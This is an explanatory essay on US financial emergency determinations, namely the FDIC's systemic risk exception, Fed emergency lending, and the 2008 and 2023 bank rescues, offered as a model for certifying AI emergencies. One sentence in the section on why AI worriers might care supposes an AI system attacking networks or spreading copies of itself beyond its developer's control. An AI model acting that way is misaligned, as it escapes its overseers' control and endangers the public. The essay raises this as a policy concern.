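# Financial systemic-risk determinations as a model for certifying an AI emergency

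## Bank runs, systemic risk and what an emergency determination does

Under United States law, a few officials can decide within hours that a bank failure or market panic endangers the whole financial system. This is an emergency determination, a formal finding by named officials that events meet a legal test for an emergency. It lets government agencies do things the law otherwise forbids, such as repaying uninsured bank deposits. Congress wrote these procedures over several decades, mostly after banking crises. The same design could in principle be used for dangers from artificial intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members introduced in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce related emergency powers.

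Four public bodies matter for the financial version. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), created in 1933, insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks. The Federal Reserve Board heads the country's central bank, the Fed, which lends to banks and supervises many of them. The Treasury is the government's finance department, and its Secretary sits in the President's cabinet. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main reform law after the 2008 financial crisis. The council can place nonbank financial companies under the Fed's supervision.

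All of this machinery exists because of a weakness in the way banks work.

### How a run closes a bank

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lends most of the money out for years. For example, a bank might have $10 million in cash and $100 million in loans, funded by $100 million of deposits and $10 million of equity, the money its shareholders put in. If every borrower repays, the bank will have $110 million to pay $100 million of deposits, so it is sound and has a $10 million cushion.

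Only $10 million of that is there today, however. Once customers ask for more, the bank cannot pay, and the authorities close it and hand it to a receiver, an official who collects what the loans will bring and shares it out. Suppose the loans lose a fifth of their value in the process, because nobody knows the borrowers as well as the bank did. The receiver then has $80 million for the $90 million the bank still owes. Customers who came early were paid in full, while those who waited get about 89 cents on the dollar.

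A depositor who expects the others to stay loses nothing by staying too, but one who expects them to leave has reason to withdraw first. Either expectation comes true when enough people hold it. Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, modeled this formally in 1983, with one outcome in which only the people who need their money withdraw it and another in which everybody does. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, argued that moving from the first outcome to the second requires something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, since they may still expect everyone else to act on it.

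Deposit insurance works by changing what depositors expect. If the FDIC promises to cover the whole $100 million, nobody gains by withdrawing first, so depositors have no reason to run. But the insurance is capped at $250,000. According to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023), more than 99 percent of accounts were under that limit at the end of 2022. Even so, uninsured deposits peaked at 46.6 percent of the total in 2021, the highest share since 1949. The depositors who still have a reason to run are therefore mostly businesses and wealthy individuals, who can move large sums by wire in minutes.

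### Short of cash, or short of assets

A bank is illiquid when it cannot pay the withdrawals that customers want today. It is insolvent when its assets, even if it holds them until they mature, will not cover its debts. The sample bank above is solvent, but a run can still make it illiquid.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, express the difference in two formulas. Write C for the bank's cash, L for its loans, D for its deposits, and θ for the number of dollars that each dollar of loans will eventually pay back. The bank is insolvent, and fails whatever its depositors do, when θ is below (D − C)/L, which for the sample bank is 90/100, or 0.90. A run can make the bank fail whenever θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L), where ρ is the share of the loans' value that closing the bank destroys. If ρ is one fifth, this second threshold is 1.125. Between 0.90 and 1.125 the bank fails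 only if its depositors run, and the sample bank, whose loans will pay back 1.00, is in this range. More equity lowers both thresholds, while being able to borrow from other banks lowers only the second.

A lender of last resort, a central bank that lends cash to a bank when nobody else will, can rescue a bank in the band. In the example, the Fed could lend $90 million against loans that will bring in $100 million; the bank pays off every nervous customer and later repays the Fed. The English journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic rule in 1873, which is to lend freely in a panic to solvent institutions, against collateral, at high rates. Some good evidence suggests that this works. During the Depression, the Fed's Atlanta branch lent generously to banks in trouble while its St. Louis branch did not, and far fewer banks suspended business in Atlanta's territory. But lending cannot make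 an insolvent bank solvent. If the loans will bring in only $85 million, the bank is $5 million short, and a loan from the Fed only changes who bears the loss.

Fear alone closes sound banks less often than one might expect from the model. Correia and colleagues studied the failures of American national banks before deposit insurance and found that receivers had collected enough to cover only 75 percent of the banks' debts on average. If closing a bank destroys none of its value, 8 percent of those failures were runs on solvent banks. If closure destroys 20 percent of the value, the share is 22 percent. The two assumptions are deliberately extreme, and the true share presumably lies between them. Bank examiners of the time mostly blamed bad loans, fraud and weak local economies, though illiquidity seems to have mattered more in the Great Depression.

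In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) then studied runs that did not end in failure, which earlier work had largely missed. They used language models to search old newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of those that suffered a run failed. They also isolated 53 runs that newspapers attributed to rumor or confusion, with no bad news about the bank or the economy behind them. Only 11 percent of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed turned out to be weak or fraudulent.

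This qualifies the textbook story, but I would not give it too much weight. Strong banks often survived by suspending withdrawals for a while, and a modern government is unlikely to consider a week of frozen payroll accounts a success. Runs were also slower then, because depositors had to queue to withdraw their money.

Officials in a crisis have to guess at a bank's condition. A bank in a run is likely to be weak, but no one can say at the time exactly how weak, because bank assets are hard to value even in calm times.

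### How one failure spreads

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had both problems at once in March 2023. The FDIC reports that the bank held $191 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, 94 percent of them uninsured. Rising interest rates had also caused paper losses on its securities that exceeded its core capital. On March 8 it announced that it had sold securities at a loss and wanted to raise new money from investors. By the end of the next day, depositors had withdrawn $42 billion, more than a fifth of the year-end total. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, later wrote that the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

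The FDIC then announced that uninsured depositors would get part of their money soon and a certificate for the rest, which was the ordinary treatment under the law. Uninsured depositors at other banks learned from this what they could expect if their own bank failed. Signature Bank, in New York, lost 20 percent of its deposits within hours that Friday, and the state closed it on Sunday.

Systemic risk is the danger that one firm's or market's failure spreads and damages the financial system and the wider economy. Economists call this spread contagion. It can happen in several ways: customers of similar banks panic, banks that have to sell assets quickly push down the price of assets that other banks hold, and firms that lose access to their accounts cannot pay staff or suppliers.

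In *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Federal Reserve economists used wire-payment records to look for banks whose outflows were more than five standard deviations from their usual pattern. They found 22, at a time when only two banks had failed. The banks that suffered runs had on average less capital and less cash than the rest, but the two groups overlapped a good deal, so nobody could have listed the banks beforehand. The full study, *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024), found that a fairly small number of large depositors drove the runs, and that many of them moved their money to the very largest banks.

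The timing of the runs makes it hard to tell how much the rescue helped, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. On Sunday, March 12, the government announced that it would protect all depositors at both failed banks, and the Fed opened a new lending program. Yet payment records show that 19 of the 22 banks had a run on Monday and only five on Friday (two had one on both days). The outflows stopped on Tuesday. The announcement may have taken a day to sink in, or the runs might have ended anyway, since most of the surviving banks had by then borrowed more than enough cash to replace what they had lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) allows for the second possibility, because two mid-sized failures posed little danger in isolation and other banks might have coped on their own. It also allows that the guarantee may have prevented a much wider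 run.

### What makes a determination

The Sunday announcement rested on an emergency determination under the FDIC's systemic risk exception. The exception has all five parts of this kind of procedure.

The first part is a legal test, set out in a statute, for what the officials must find. For the exception, they must find that the normal way of handling a failed bank "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and that the proposed action would avoid or soften those effects. The second part is the named signatories. The boards of the FDIC and the Fed must each recommend the step in writing by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President. Each required approval is a key, meaning the determination cannot go ahead without it. The third part is the power that the determination unlocks, which lets the FDIC pay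 uninsured depositors even when that is not the cheapest way to deal with the bank. The last two parts apply after the decision. The Treasury Secretary must keep a record of it and notify the relevant committees of Congress within three days, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, must review what happened.

Other laws set different conditions and allow different actions. The Fed can use its emergency lending power, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, only in "unusual and exigent circumstances." According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, this lending also requires the votes of at least five Board members and, since 2010, the Treasury Secretary's prior approval. FSOC must also make a formal finding before it places a company under Fed supervision, but that finding leads to closer oversight and provides no money.

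A political statement that something is an emergency has none of these parts. A President can tell reporters that the banks are in crisis, or a senator can say the same about AI, without giving any agency a new power. Nobody has to sign the statement, and no auditor later reviews the evidence for it. It can still have large effects, especially in banking, where people act on what they think others believe. A determination, by contrast, changes what officials may lawfully do. The distinction also protects against alarm, because officials who are frightened but cannot honestly find that the test is met gain no new powers.

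### Why people worried about AI might care

Silicon Valley Bank announced its losses on a Wednesday and was shut by Friday morning. By Sunday evening, the government had waived a rule for it and for a second bank. Congress did not have to pass anything that weekend because it had written both the rule and the exception in 1991. The exception was first used in 2008.

Some people expect that a dangerous AI system could cause harm about as fast as a bank run, for example by attacking computer networks or by spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control. Passing a law takes months at best. The financial model appeals to these people because legislators decide in advance what counts as an emergency, who must agree that there is one, what the government may then do and who checks afterwards. In a crisis, a few officials have only to decide whether the facts fit. An AI emergency certification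 would be an official finding that a danger from an AI system meets such a definition. There appears to be no federal statute dedicated to this kind of certification.

The model has drawbacks even in finance. The Congressional Research Service warns that broad emergency powers can give policymakers "itchy trigger fingers", so that they act before anyone has shown the need. Bank failures are at least familiar. A failing bank has a balance sheet and a regulator who has already examined it from the inside, and there is a long record of earlier cases to argue from. Congress wrote the procedure after decades of bank runs, and it is unclear how much of it would suit AI, a danger with a far shorter history.

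## The FDIC's systemic risk exception

Until 1991, the FDIC had considerable freedom in handling troubled banks, and cost was only one consideration. The best-known case was Continental Illinois in Chicago, one of the country's ten largest banks, which suffered a run in May 1984. Much of its money came from large depositors, many of them foreign, whose balances were far above the insurance limit. The FDIC promised to protect all of them, along with the bank's other general creditors, and kept the bank open. At the time, the law let the FDIC's own board approve such aid if it judged a bank essential to its community. After the rescue, large depositors had reason to think their money was safer in a very big bank than in a small one.

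Many more banks failed in the rest of the decade. Regulators often let weak banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the Congressional Research Service says that in many cases this made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded with the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991, which made supervisors step in earlier when a bank got into trouble. The act also imposed the least-cost rule, which requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The FDIC can depart from that rule only under the systemic risk exception.

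To apply the rule, the FDIC must estimate the present-value cost of each possible way of dealing with the bank, write down its assumptions and choose the cheapest. It can pay the insured depositors and sell the bank's assets itself, move only the insured deposits to another bank, or, as it has most often done, sell some or all of the bank to a buyer.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits, of which $60 million are insured, and assets that will sell for $80 million. If the FDIC pays the insured depositors, it takes over their claim on the failed bank and recovers 80 cents on the dollar, or $48 million. The insurance fund loses $12 million, and the uninsured depositors lose $8 million of their $40 million. Covering everybody would cost the fund $20 million, so the least-cost rule forbids it. But if a buyer offers to take over the whole bank, including every deposit, in return for $11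 million from the FDIC, the rule favors that offer and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. The rule therefore allows full protection only when it is the least costly option for the fund. Without such an offer, the systemic risk exception lets the FDIC spend the extra $8 million to cover everybody.

### What officials have to do

The boards of the FDIC and the Fed must first recommend the exception, each by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary then decides whether to approve it after consulting the President. The law does not require the President's signature, but the Secretary is unlikely to ignore the President's view because the President can dismiss the Secretary.

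Lawyers have argued about how broadly to read the Secretary's two required findings, but their structure is fairly clear. The first is that following the least-cost rule would do serious harm. That harm has to come from handling the failure in the cheapest way, so a bank's failure can be very harmful without meeting the test. The second finding rules out a costly rescue that would not help.

The Secretary's record, the notice to Congress and the review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) come after the determination. The FDIC must recover any loss to the insurance fund through a special assessment on the industry. In 2010, in response to the financial crisis, Congress limited the exception to banks that the FDIC has taken over as receiver.

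### Three determinations in 2008 and 2009

Officials did not use the exception for 17 years. The first case was Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest banking organization, which had lost more than $9 billion in the first half of 2008. By late September the FDIC had concluded that Wachovia would soon be unable to pay what it owed.

According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), the FDIC and the Fed expected that a least-cost resolution of Wachovia's main bank would cost the insurance fund nothing. They recommended the exception anyway because the losses would have fallen on some of the bank's bondholders and on its foreign depositors. Washington Mutual, a large savings institution, had just failed with heavy losses for its bondholders, and officials feared that a repeat would make investors and foreign depositors pull their money from other American banks.

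Citigroup and Wells Fargo both bid for Wachovia on September 28, and the FDIC accepted Citigroup's bid. Citigroup would absorb the first $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool of Wachovia's loans. The FDIC would cover any further losses in exchange for $12 billion in Citigroup preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The Treasury Secretary made the determination on September 29. A few days later, Wachovia agreed to merge with Wells Fargo without FDIC assistance, so the guarantee never took effect. Treasury and FDIC officials still regarded the announcement as a success because Wachovia had opened on September 29 and met its obligations, but GAO noted that nobody can know how much damage a failure would have done.

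The second determination, on October 14, 2008, covered the whole industry. Banks had become so reluctant to lend to one another that the interest rate on three-month interbank loans rose more than four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate. The FDIC set up the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program, which was open to healthy banks and their parent companies. Through the program, the FDIC guaranteed new debt that these firms issued and lifted the insurance cap on checking accounts that pay no interest, which belong mostly to businesses and local governments.

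The FDIC enrolled every eligible firm free for a month, then charged fees to those that did not opt out. It wanted broad participation partly so that nobody would take joining as a sign of weakness. More than 90 percent of the banks with over $10 billion in assets stayed in, and participants issued more than $600 billion of guaranteed debt. By the end of 2009, the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges and incurred $6.6 billion in claims. Almost all the claims came from the deposit guarantees, which had brought in only $639 million in fees.

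GAO found some support for the agencies' reading, but doubted that Congress had meant a provision about resolving troubled banks to authorize a program for healthy ones. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress ruled out such programs under the exception by limiting it to banks in receivership, and created a separate authority for debt guarantees.

The FDIC also extended both halves of the program in 2009, when conditions had improved but had not returned to normal. After consulting other regulators, it concluded that it did not need a new determination. Extending a power without a new determination may be harmless for a voluntary program with fees, but it would be a more serious flaw in a power to restrain someone, such as an order that stops a company from running an AI model, because the company could not opt out.

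The third determination was for Citigroup, whose share price had fallen from over $14 to under $4 during November 2008. The Fed listed the banks with the largest direct exposures to Citigroup and estimated that the most exposed could lose about 2.6 percent of its core regulatory capital. A loss of that size would not normally make a bank fail, so the case for acting rested mostly on effects that were harder to measure. Citigroup had more than $500 billion of foreign deposits, which customers might have withdrawn, and it was a major participant in payment systems and derivatives markets. Officials also worried that investors would start to doubt other banks that, like Citigroup, reported plenty of capital.

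On November 23 the agencies announced that they would share losses on a pool of about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion and a tenth of the rest. The Treasury would cover up to $5 billion of the remainder and the FDIC up to $10 billion. The Treasury also put $20 billion of capital into the company. Citigroup's shares rose 58 percent the next day, though confidence fell sharply again early in 2009. By September 2009 Citigroup had recognized only $5.3 billion of losses on the pool. The parties ended the arrangement that December, and neither the Treasury nor the FDIC had to cover any losses.

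### Rescues that nobody signed

The Treasury Secretary did not sign the Citigroup determination until January 15, 2009, nearly two months after the announcement. The Secretary never signed determinations for two other plans, although both boards had recommended them in writing and the agencies had announced them. The first was to guarantee up to $118 billion of Bank of America's assets, and the second was to guarantee financing for investors who bought troubled loans from banks.

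| Action | Announced | Treasury determination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | September 29, 2008 | Same day | Never took effect |
| Debt and deposit guarantees | October 14, 2008 | Same day | Carried out and extended |
| Citigroup | November 23, 2008 | January 15, 2009 | In force until December 2009, never paid out |
| Bank of America | January 16, 2009 | None | Never finalized |
| Legacy Loans Program | March 23, 2009 | None | Never went beyond a pilot |
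| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | March 12, 2023 | Same day, one for each bank | All depositors protected |

The Congressional Research Service counts all six rows as uses of the exception. GAO counts only those with a determination, which gives three for 2008 and 2009. The FDIC carried out two of those three, but not the one for Wachovia.

The difference in counting matters because the announcements themselves had effects. Bank of America agreed to pay the government $425 million to end a guarantee that it had never formally received, and the agreement acknowledged that the bank had benefited from the announcement. But unless the Secretary signs a determination, the Treasury does not have to consult the President, write down its reasons or notify Congress, and GAO does not have to review the action. GAO called such announcements de facto determinations and suggested that Congress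 require the Treasury to record its reasons whenever it decides not to make a determination for an action that officials have already announced.

The same gap could arise in an AI emergency. If a senior official publicly called a model dangerous and its developer withdrew it the same afternoon, the government would have got what it wanted without anyone having to present evidence. The withdrawal might be a good outcome in some cases, but nobody would be required to check whether it was.

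### March 8 to 12, 2023

The next use came 14 years later, under the narrower law. GAO reviewed the exception again in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), which says the whole process took roughly two days. GAO gives the date of each step but not the hour of each vote.

The run that followed Silicon Valley Bank's March 8 announcement ended on Friday morning, when California's regulator closed the bank, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency. As receiver, the FDIC at first moved only the insured deposits to a new institution, the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara.

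Several other banks with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to meet withdrawals that day, according to FDIC documents from the time. Either too many customers wanted their money at once, or losses on securities had reduced the amount the banks could borrow. An index of regional bank shares ended its worst week since 2009.

Over the weekend, staff at the FDIC, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, collected figures directly from the banks they oversaw. FDIC examiners were in frequent contact with the banks that seemed most at risk and asked for updated figures on their securities, cash and uninsured deposits. Fed staff tracked how much banks were borrowing from the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for short-term loans. They also asked what kinds of customers were leaving, and the FDIC found that several customers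 making large withdrawals were companies.

The Treasury had less direct information. Its staff relied on ten-week-old public filings from December 31 for banks' balance sheets, and learned from the other agencies that runs were under way at more banks. They also spoke to asset managers, representatives of banks in a similar position and a venture capital trade association. Some of these people had an obvious interest in the decision, since most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were linked to venture-backed companies. GAO does not suggest that their views decided the matter.

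The FDIC and the Fed put forward six grounds for the exception. They expected a least-cost resolution to cause:

- withdrawals from other banks
- a shortage of cash at those banks
- less lending to households and businesses
- missed payrolls and payments at companies that could not reach their accounts
- a loss of confidence among investors
- damage to the wider economy

The evidence for the steps in this argument was uneven. Staff could observe withdrawals and cash shortages almost as they happened, but they drew on earlier crises for the effect on lending, and partly on economic theory for the effect on the wider economy. This is probably unavoidable, because by the time officials can measure a fall in lending, it is too late to prevent it. The later steps therefore depended on judgment about how banks and companies usually behave, which officials could make only because they had seen many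 banking crises before.

The agencies' lawyers turned the staff analysis into formal papers, and the FDIC's legal staff showed drafts to the Treasury, the Comptroller's office and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the FDIC board met. Both boards voted unanimously to recommend the exception. Treasury staff advised the Secretary to accept, arguing that a least-cost resolution would very likely impose losses on uninsured depositors and that similar depositors elsewhere might then withdraw their money.

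On Sunday, March 12, the Secretary signed two determinations, one for Silicon Valley Bank and one for Signature, which New York's regulator closed that day. Over Sunday and Monday, the FDIC moved all of both banks' deposits, about $119 billion from Silicon Valley Bank and $88.6 billion from Signature, into bridge banks, which are temporary banks that the FDIC runs while it looks for buyers.

When the banks failed, about 88 percent of deposits at the first and 67 percent at the second were uninsured, roughly $164 billion in total. The FDIC later estimated that protecting this money cost $16.7 billion. If the two figures cover the same deposits, uninsured depositors would eventually have lost around 10 percent of their money without the exception. Officials did not have that estimate on the weekend, and they were also concerned about delay, because a company that will recover 90 percent of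 its cash in several months may still be unable to pay its staff on Friday.

### Whether the intervention worked

GAO compared financial indicators from before and after the weekend and concluded in January 2025 that the FDIC's actions "likely helped prevent further financial instability." Deposits at banks outside the largest 25 fell for two weeks and then began to recover, and by the end of March those banks had cut most of their emergency borrowing. Regional bank shares stopped falling after March 13.

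Other indicators improved more slowly. GAO looked at credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. They become more expensive when investors think default is more likely. For 11 parent companies of regional banks similar to the two that had failed, the cost kept rising until the end of March and stayed mostly above its 2022 levels for the rest of the year, so the determinations did not immediately restore confidence in regional banks.

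Some evidence also suggests that the shock was smaller than officials had feared. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's broad index of financial conditions showed conditions tightening but still looser than their average since 1971. The extra interest that large financial companies paid on short-term borrowing peaked at levels reached several times in 2022. GAO cannot tell whether these numbers reflect a successful rescue or a panic that was never going to spread very far.

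The Fed announced its lending program at the same time, and GAO considers it impossible to separate the program's effects from those of the FDIC's actions. Staff at the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury, the agencies that made the decision, believe that the FDIC's actions helped to contain the panic, but the FDIC and the Fed accept that it is difficult to attribute the recovery directly to those actions.

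GAO's findings moderately support the decision but give little guidance on whether a weaker one, such as the lending program alone, would have been enough. GAO did establish that the officials followed the required steps and kept records of them. An auditor can check this after any emergency, even if no one can work out what would have happened otherwise. Critics have other objections, especially that depositors may now expect protection next time, and GAO shares some of that concern.

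### New reporting duties in 2026

GAO published this review 22 months after the determinations. Its review of the 2008 cases came about a year and a half after the first of them. Congress has since shortened the wait. On December 1, 2025, the House passed the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act* (H.R. 3716), sponsored by Representative Al Green, a Texas Democrat. The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, and the stand-alone version went no further. Green's office announced in *Congressman Al Green's H.R. 3716* (2026) that the House passed the text again in February 2026 as part of a large housing bill.

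That housing bill became law on July 11, 2026, after a final House vote of 358 to 32 (Orrick, *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president's signature*, 2026). The bank provision is Section 905.

Under the version the House passed in December, GAO must report within 60 days of a determination and again 180 days after that. It must still cover the basis for the determination, its purpose and its likely effect on the behavior of banks and depositors. It must also examine the failed bank's mismanagement and pay practices, shortcomings in its supervision, the regulators' response to the failure, and the role of outsiders such as auditors and credit rating agencies.

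The failed bank's federal supervisor must write a report within 90 days, and another 210 days later. It must hand over its examination reports and formal warnings from the previous three years, identify its own shortcomings and recommend changes. The agency must publish as much of this as it can. Before withholding anything, it must consult the leaders of both parties on the two banking committees. It must then give the committees the withheld material with a written explanation. The agency may take an extra 60 days if it is still working to keep the banking system stable. *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026) describes the enacted section similarly, with a wider GAO review and a supervisor's report within 90 days.

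Lawyers disagree about when the section takes effect. Haas and colleagues say this part of the act takes effect on January 7, 2027, while Orrick says most provisions took effect immediately. January 7 is 180 days after enactment, the same delay Congress set for the act's best-known measure, a ban on further house purchases by large investors.

The new deadlines run from the date of a determination, so they do not address the announcements that troubled GAO in 2010. They do require an agency that recommends the exception for a bank it oversaw to publish an account of its own mistakes within about three months. That should make supervisors more careful in ordinary times, but could also make an agency slower to recommend the exception when its own record is poor. Nobody has yet used the exception under the new rules, so there is no evidence on which effect is larger.

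## The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power and the limits set in 2010

The systemic risk exception is for banks with insured deposits, but two of the firms that worried officials most in September 2008 were Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, and American International Group (AIG), the country's biggest insurance company. For firms like these, the government relied on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Fed lend beyond its usual borrowers in an emergency. The Fed rescued AIG but not Lehman, and people still argue about whether the law explains the difference. Congress rewrote Section 13(3) in 2010.

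### A power from the Depression

Thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, and many sound businesses had nowhere to borrow. As Wheelock recounts, Fed governor Charles Hamlin wrote to Senator Carter Glass in July 1932 that large areas of the country had no banks left. House Speaker John Nance Garner was already trying to let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, lend to anybody. According to Long's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, President Hoover vetoed Garner's bill, and Glass proposed Section 13(3) as a narrower alternative. It became law on July 21, 1932.

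In *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, Sastry (2018) concludes from the debates over the provision that Congress wanted the Fed to lend directly to individuals and ordinary businesses, not just to struggling financial firms. In 2008, the Fed lent mostly to financial firms.

Under the 1932 text, at least five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to vote for the lending (fewer can now be enough if members are unavailable). They had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", a phrase with no precise legal definition. The Board could then authorize a Federal Reserve Bank, one of the Fed's regional branches, to make the loan. The Reserve Bank needed evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks and had to be satisfied with the security for the loan.

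The loan also had to be a "discount", in which the lender buys a borrower's promise to pay, such as a note for $100 due in 30 days, for slightly less than its face value. Until 1991, the Fed could accept only the kinds of debt it accepted from banks, which were mostly short-term business debts.

The Reserve Banks made only 123 of these loans between 1932 and 1936, for a total of $1.5 million, and made no loans to nonbanks under Section 13(3) after that until 2008. Congress loosened the law in 1991, in the same act that created the systemic risk exception. Securities firms had run short of cash in the stock market crash of 1987, and they did not necessarily own the kinds of paper that the Fed could accept, so Senator Christopher Dodd sponsored an amendment that removed the restriction. The amendment left the choice of collateral largely to the Reserve Banks, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010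 took much of that freedom away.

### Why AIG and not Lehman?

The Fed first made big use of this power in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns suffered a run. The Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion to survive the weekend. It then lent $29 billion to Maiden Lane, a company it had created to buy Bear's troubled assets, so that JPMorgan Chase would take over the rest. The law allowed the Fed to make loans but not to buy a firm's assets, and the Fed got around this by lending to a buyer it controlled. It also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which made overnight loans to the securities firms that traded government bonds with the Fed, including Lehman.

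Lehman ran out of money in the week of September 8. On Friday evening, officials called the heads of the largest financial firms to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told them there would be no public money for Lehman. By Sunday the firms had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hard-to-sell assets, and the British bank Barclays was willing to buy the company. But someone had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed. Barclays could not do this without a shareholder vote, and the British authorities would not waive that rule.

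Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9 percent government stake in the company. AIG shareholders later sued over the stake.

Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that saving the Barclays deal would have required the Fed to issue a "naked" guarantee, with no security and no limit, which the law did not allow. Lehman did not have enough collateral to secure a guarantee large enough to stop a run. AIG, in his view, did have good collateral, because it owned sound insurance businesses and handed over share certificates before it received any money. Bernanke (2010), then Fed chairman, similarly told Congress in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* that Lehman needed both new capital and an open-ended guarantee, and that no agency could lawfully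 provide either.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) gives a less favorable account of the AIG loan, describing it as backed by AIG's general assets, with no specific securities pledged. It notes that the Fed had doubts about collateral in some of its other rescues too.

Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, rejected the Fed's explanation. "We had the collateral. We had the capital," he said, according to The Fiscal Times' *Panel Investigates Lehman Brothers Collapse* (2010).

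Ball (2016), an economist at Johns Hopkins University, supports the first half of that claim in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, using Lehman's balance sheet. On realistic values, Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and about the same amount of debt, but $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded repayment at once and Lehman could not sell anything, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion (570 − 115), and could have pledged all $570 billion of assets for the loan. The Fed would have lost money only if the assets had turned out to be worth more than about a fifth less than this, because it would be paid before the holders of the long-term debt.

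Ball estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility would have accepted as collateral. On those estimates, the Fed could have kept Lehman open with ordinary secured lending, rather than the guarantee that Baxter described, while Barclays held its shareholder vote or another solution was found.

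Ball also found no evidence that officials at the time had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that legal barriers had deterred them. On September 23, 2008, Bernanke told Congress that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare for a failure. He first cited inadequate collateral two weeks later, and has since said that he regrets not being more straightforward in September. The Commission later asked him for the dollar size of the collateral shortfall and did not get an answer.

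The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London business borrow from the facility. A week later, it let the London businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. Ball thinks that officials were worried about political reaction to a bailout and did not foresee how much damage the bankruptcy would do. He also argues that Paulson made the decision, although the law gave that power to the Fed.

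Ball's case that Lehman could have survived is weaker. Lehman reported $28 billion of equity, but other firms thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its true equity between minus $2 billion and $13 billion. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he still did not know whether Lehman had been solvent. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball by two other economists, doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. On the Fed's authority to lend, Ball notes that Section 13(3) did not then require borrowers to be solvent.

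Ball's legal argument is stronger, mainly because nobody has produced an analysis showing a shortfall, though a rescue might still have been unwise. The legal test was whether the security satisfied the Reserve Bank, so officials who did not want to lend could say they were not satisfied, and outsiders could not easily prove them wrong.

The law still does not require the Fed to explain why it refused to lend. A certification process for AI emergencies could have the same weakness if it required a written justification only when officials declare an emergency. Failing to act on a dangerous AI system might do more harm than a false alarm, and a reviewer would need a record of why officials did not act.

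### What Congress changed

Lending under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and the Fed made a profit of more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG. But the rescues of individual firms were very unpopular, and Congress tried to ban them in the Dodd-Frank Act while keeping the Fed's ability to lend to whole markets.

The most important change limited who can borrow. The old text allowed loans to any "individual, partnership, or corporation". The new text allows loans only to participants in a program "with broad-based eligibility". A program does not qualify if its purpose is to save a single company from bankruptcy or take assets off that company's books.

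The Fed may also no longer lend to an insolvent borrower, which the act defines as one already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. A program's purpose must be to supply cash to the financial system, not to help a failing financial company. The Fed must value all collateral, and the collateral must be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses.

In 2008 the Federal Reserve Board could approve emergency loans under Section 13(3) on its own. It now needs the Treasury Secretary's approval before it sets up any lending program. This requirement would have made little difference in the crisis, since the Secretary supported every Section 13(3) loan the Fed made in 2008, but it does make the Fed more dependent on the President's administration.

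Within seven days of authorizing a loan, the Fed must report to the banking committees of both houses of Congress. The report names the borrowers and gives the amounts, the collateral, the expected cost to taxpayers and the reasons for the loan. The Fed must then update the committees on the collateral, income and costs every 30 days. If the Fed's chair asks in writing, only the leaders of the two committees see the borrowers' names and the amounts they borrowed. The public gets the lending records one year after a program closes or two years after it stops lending, whichever comes first.

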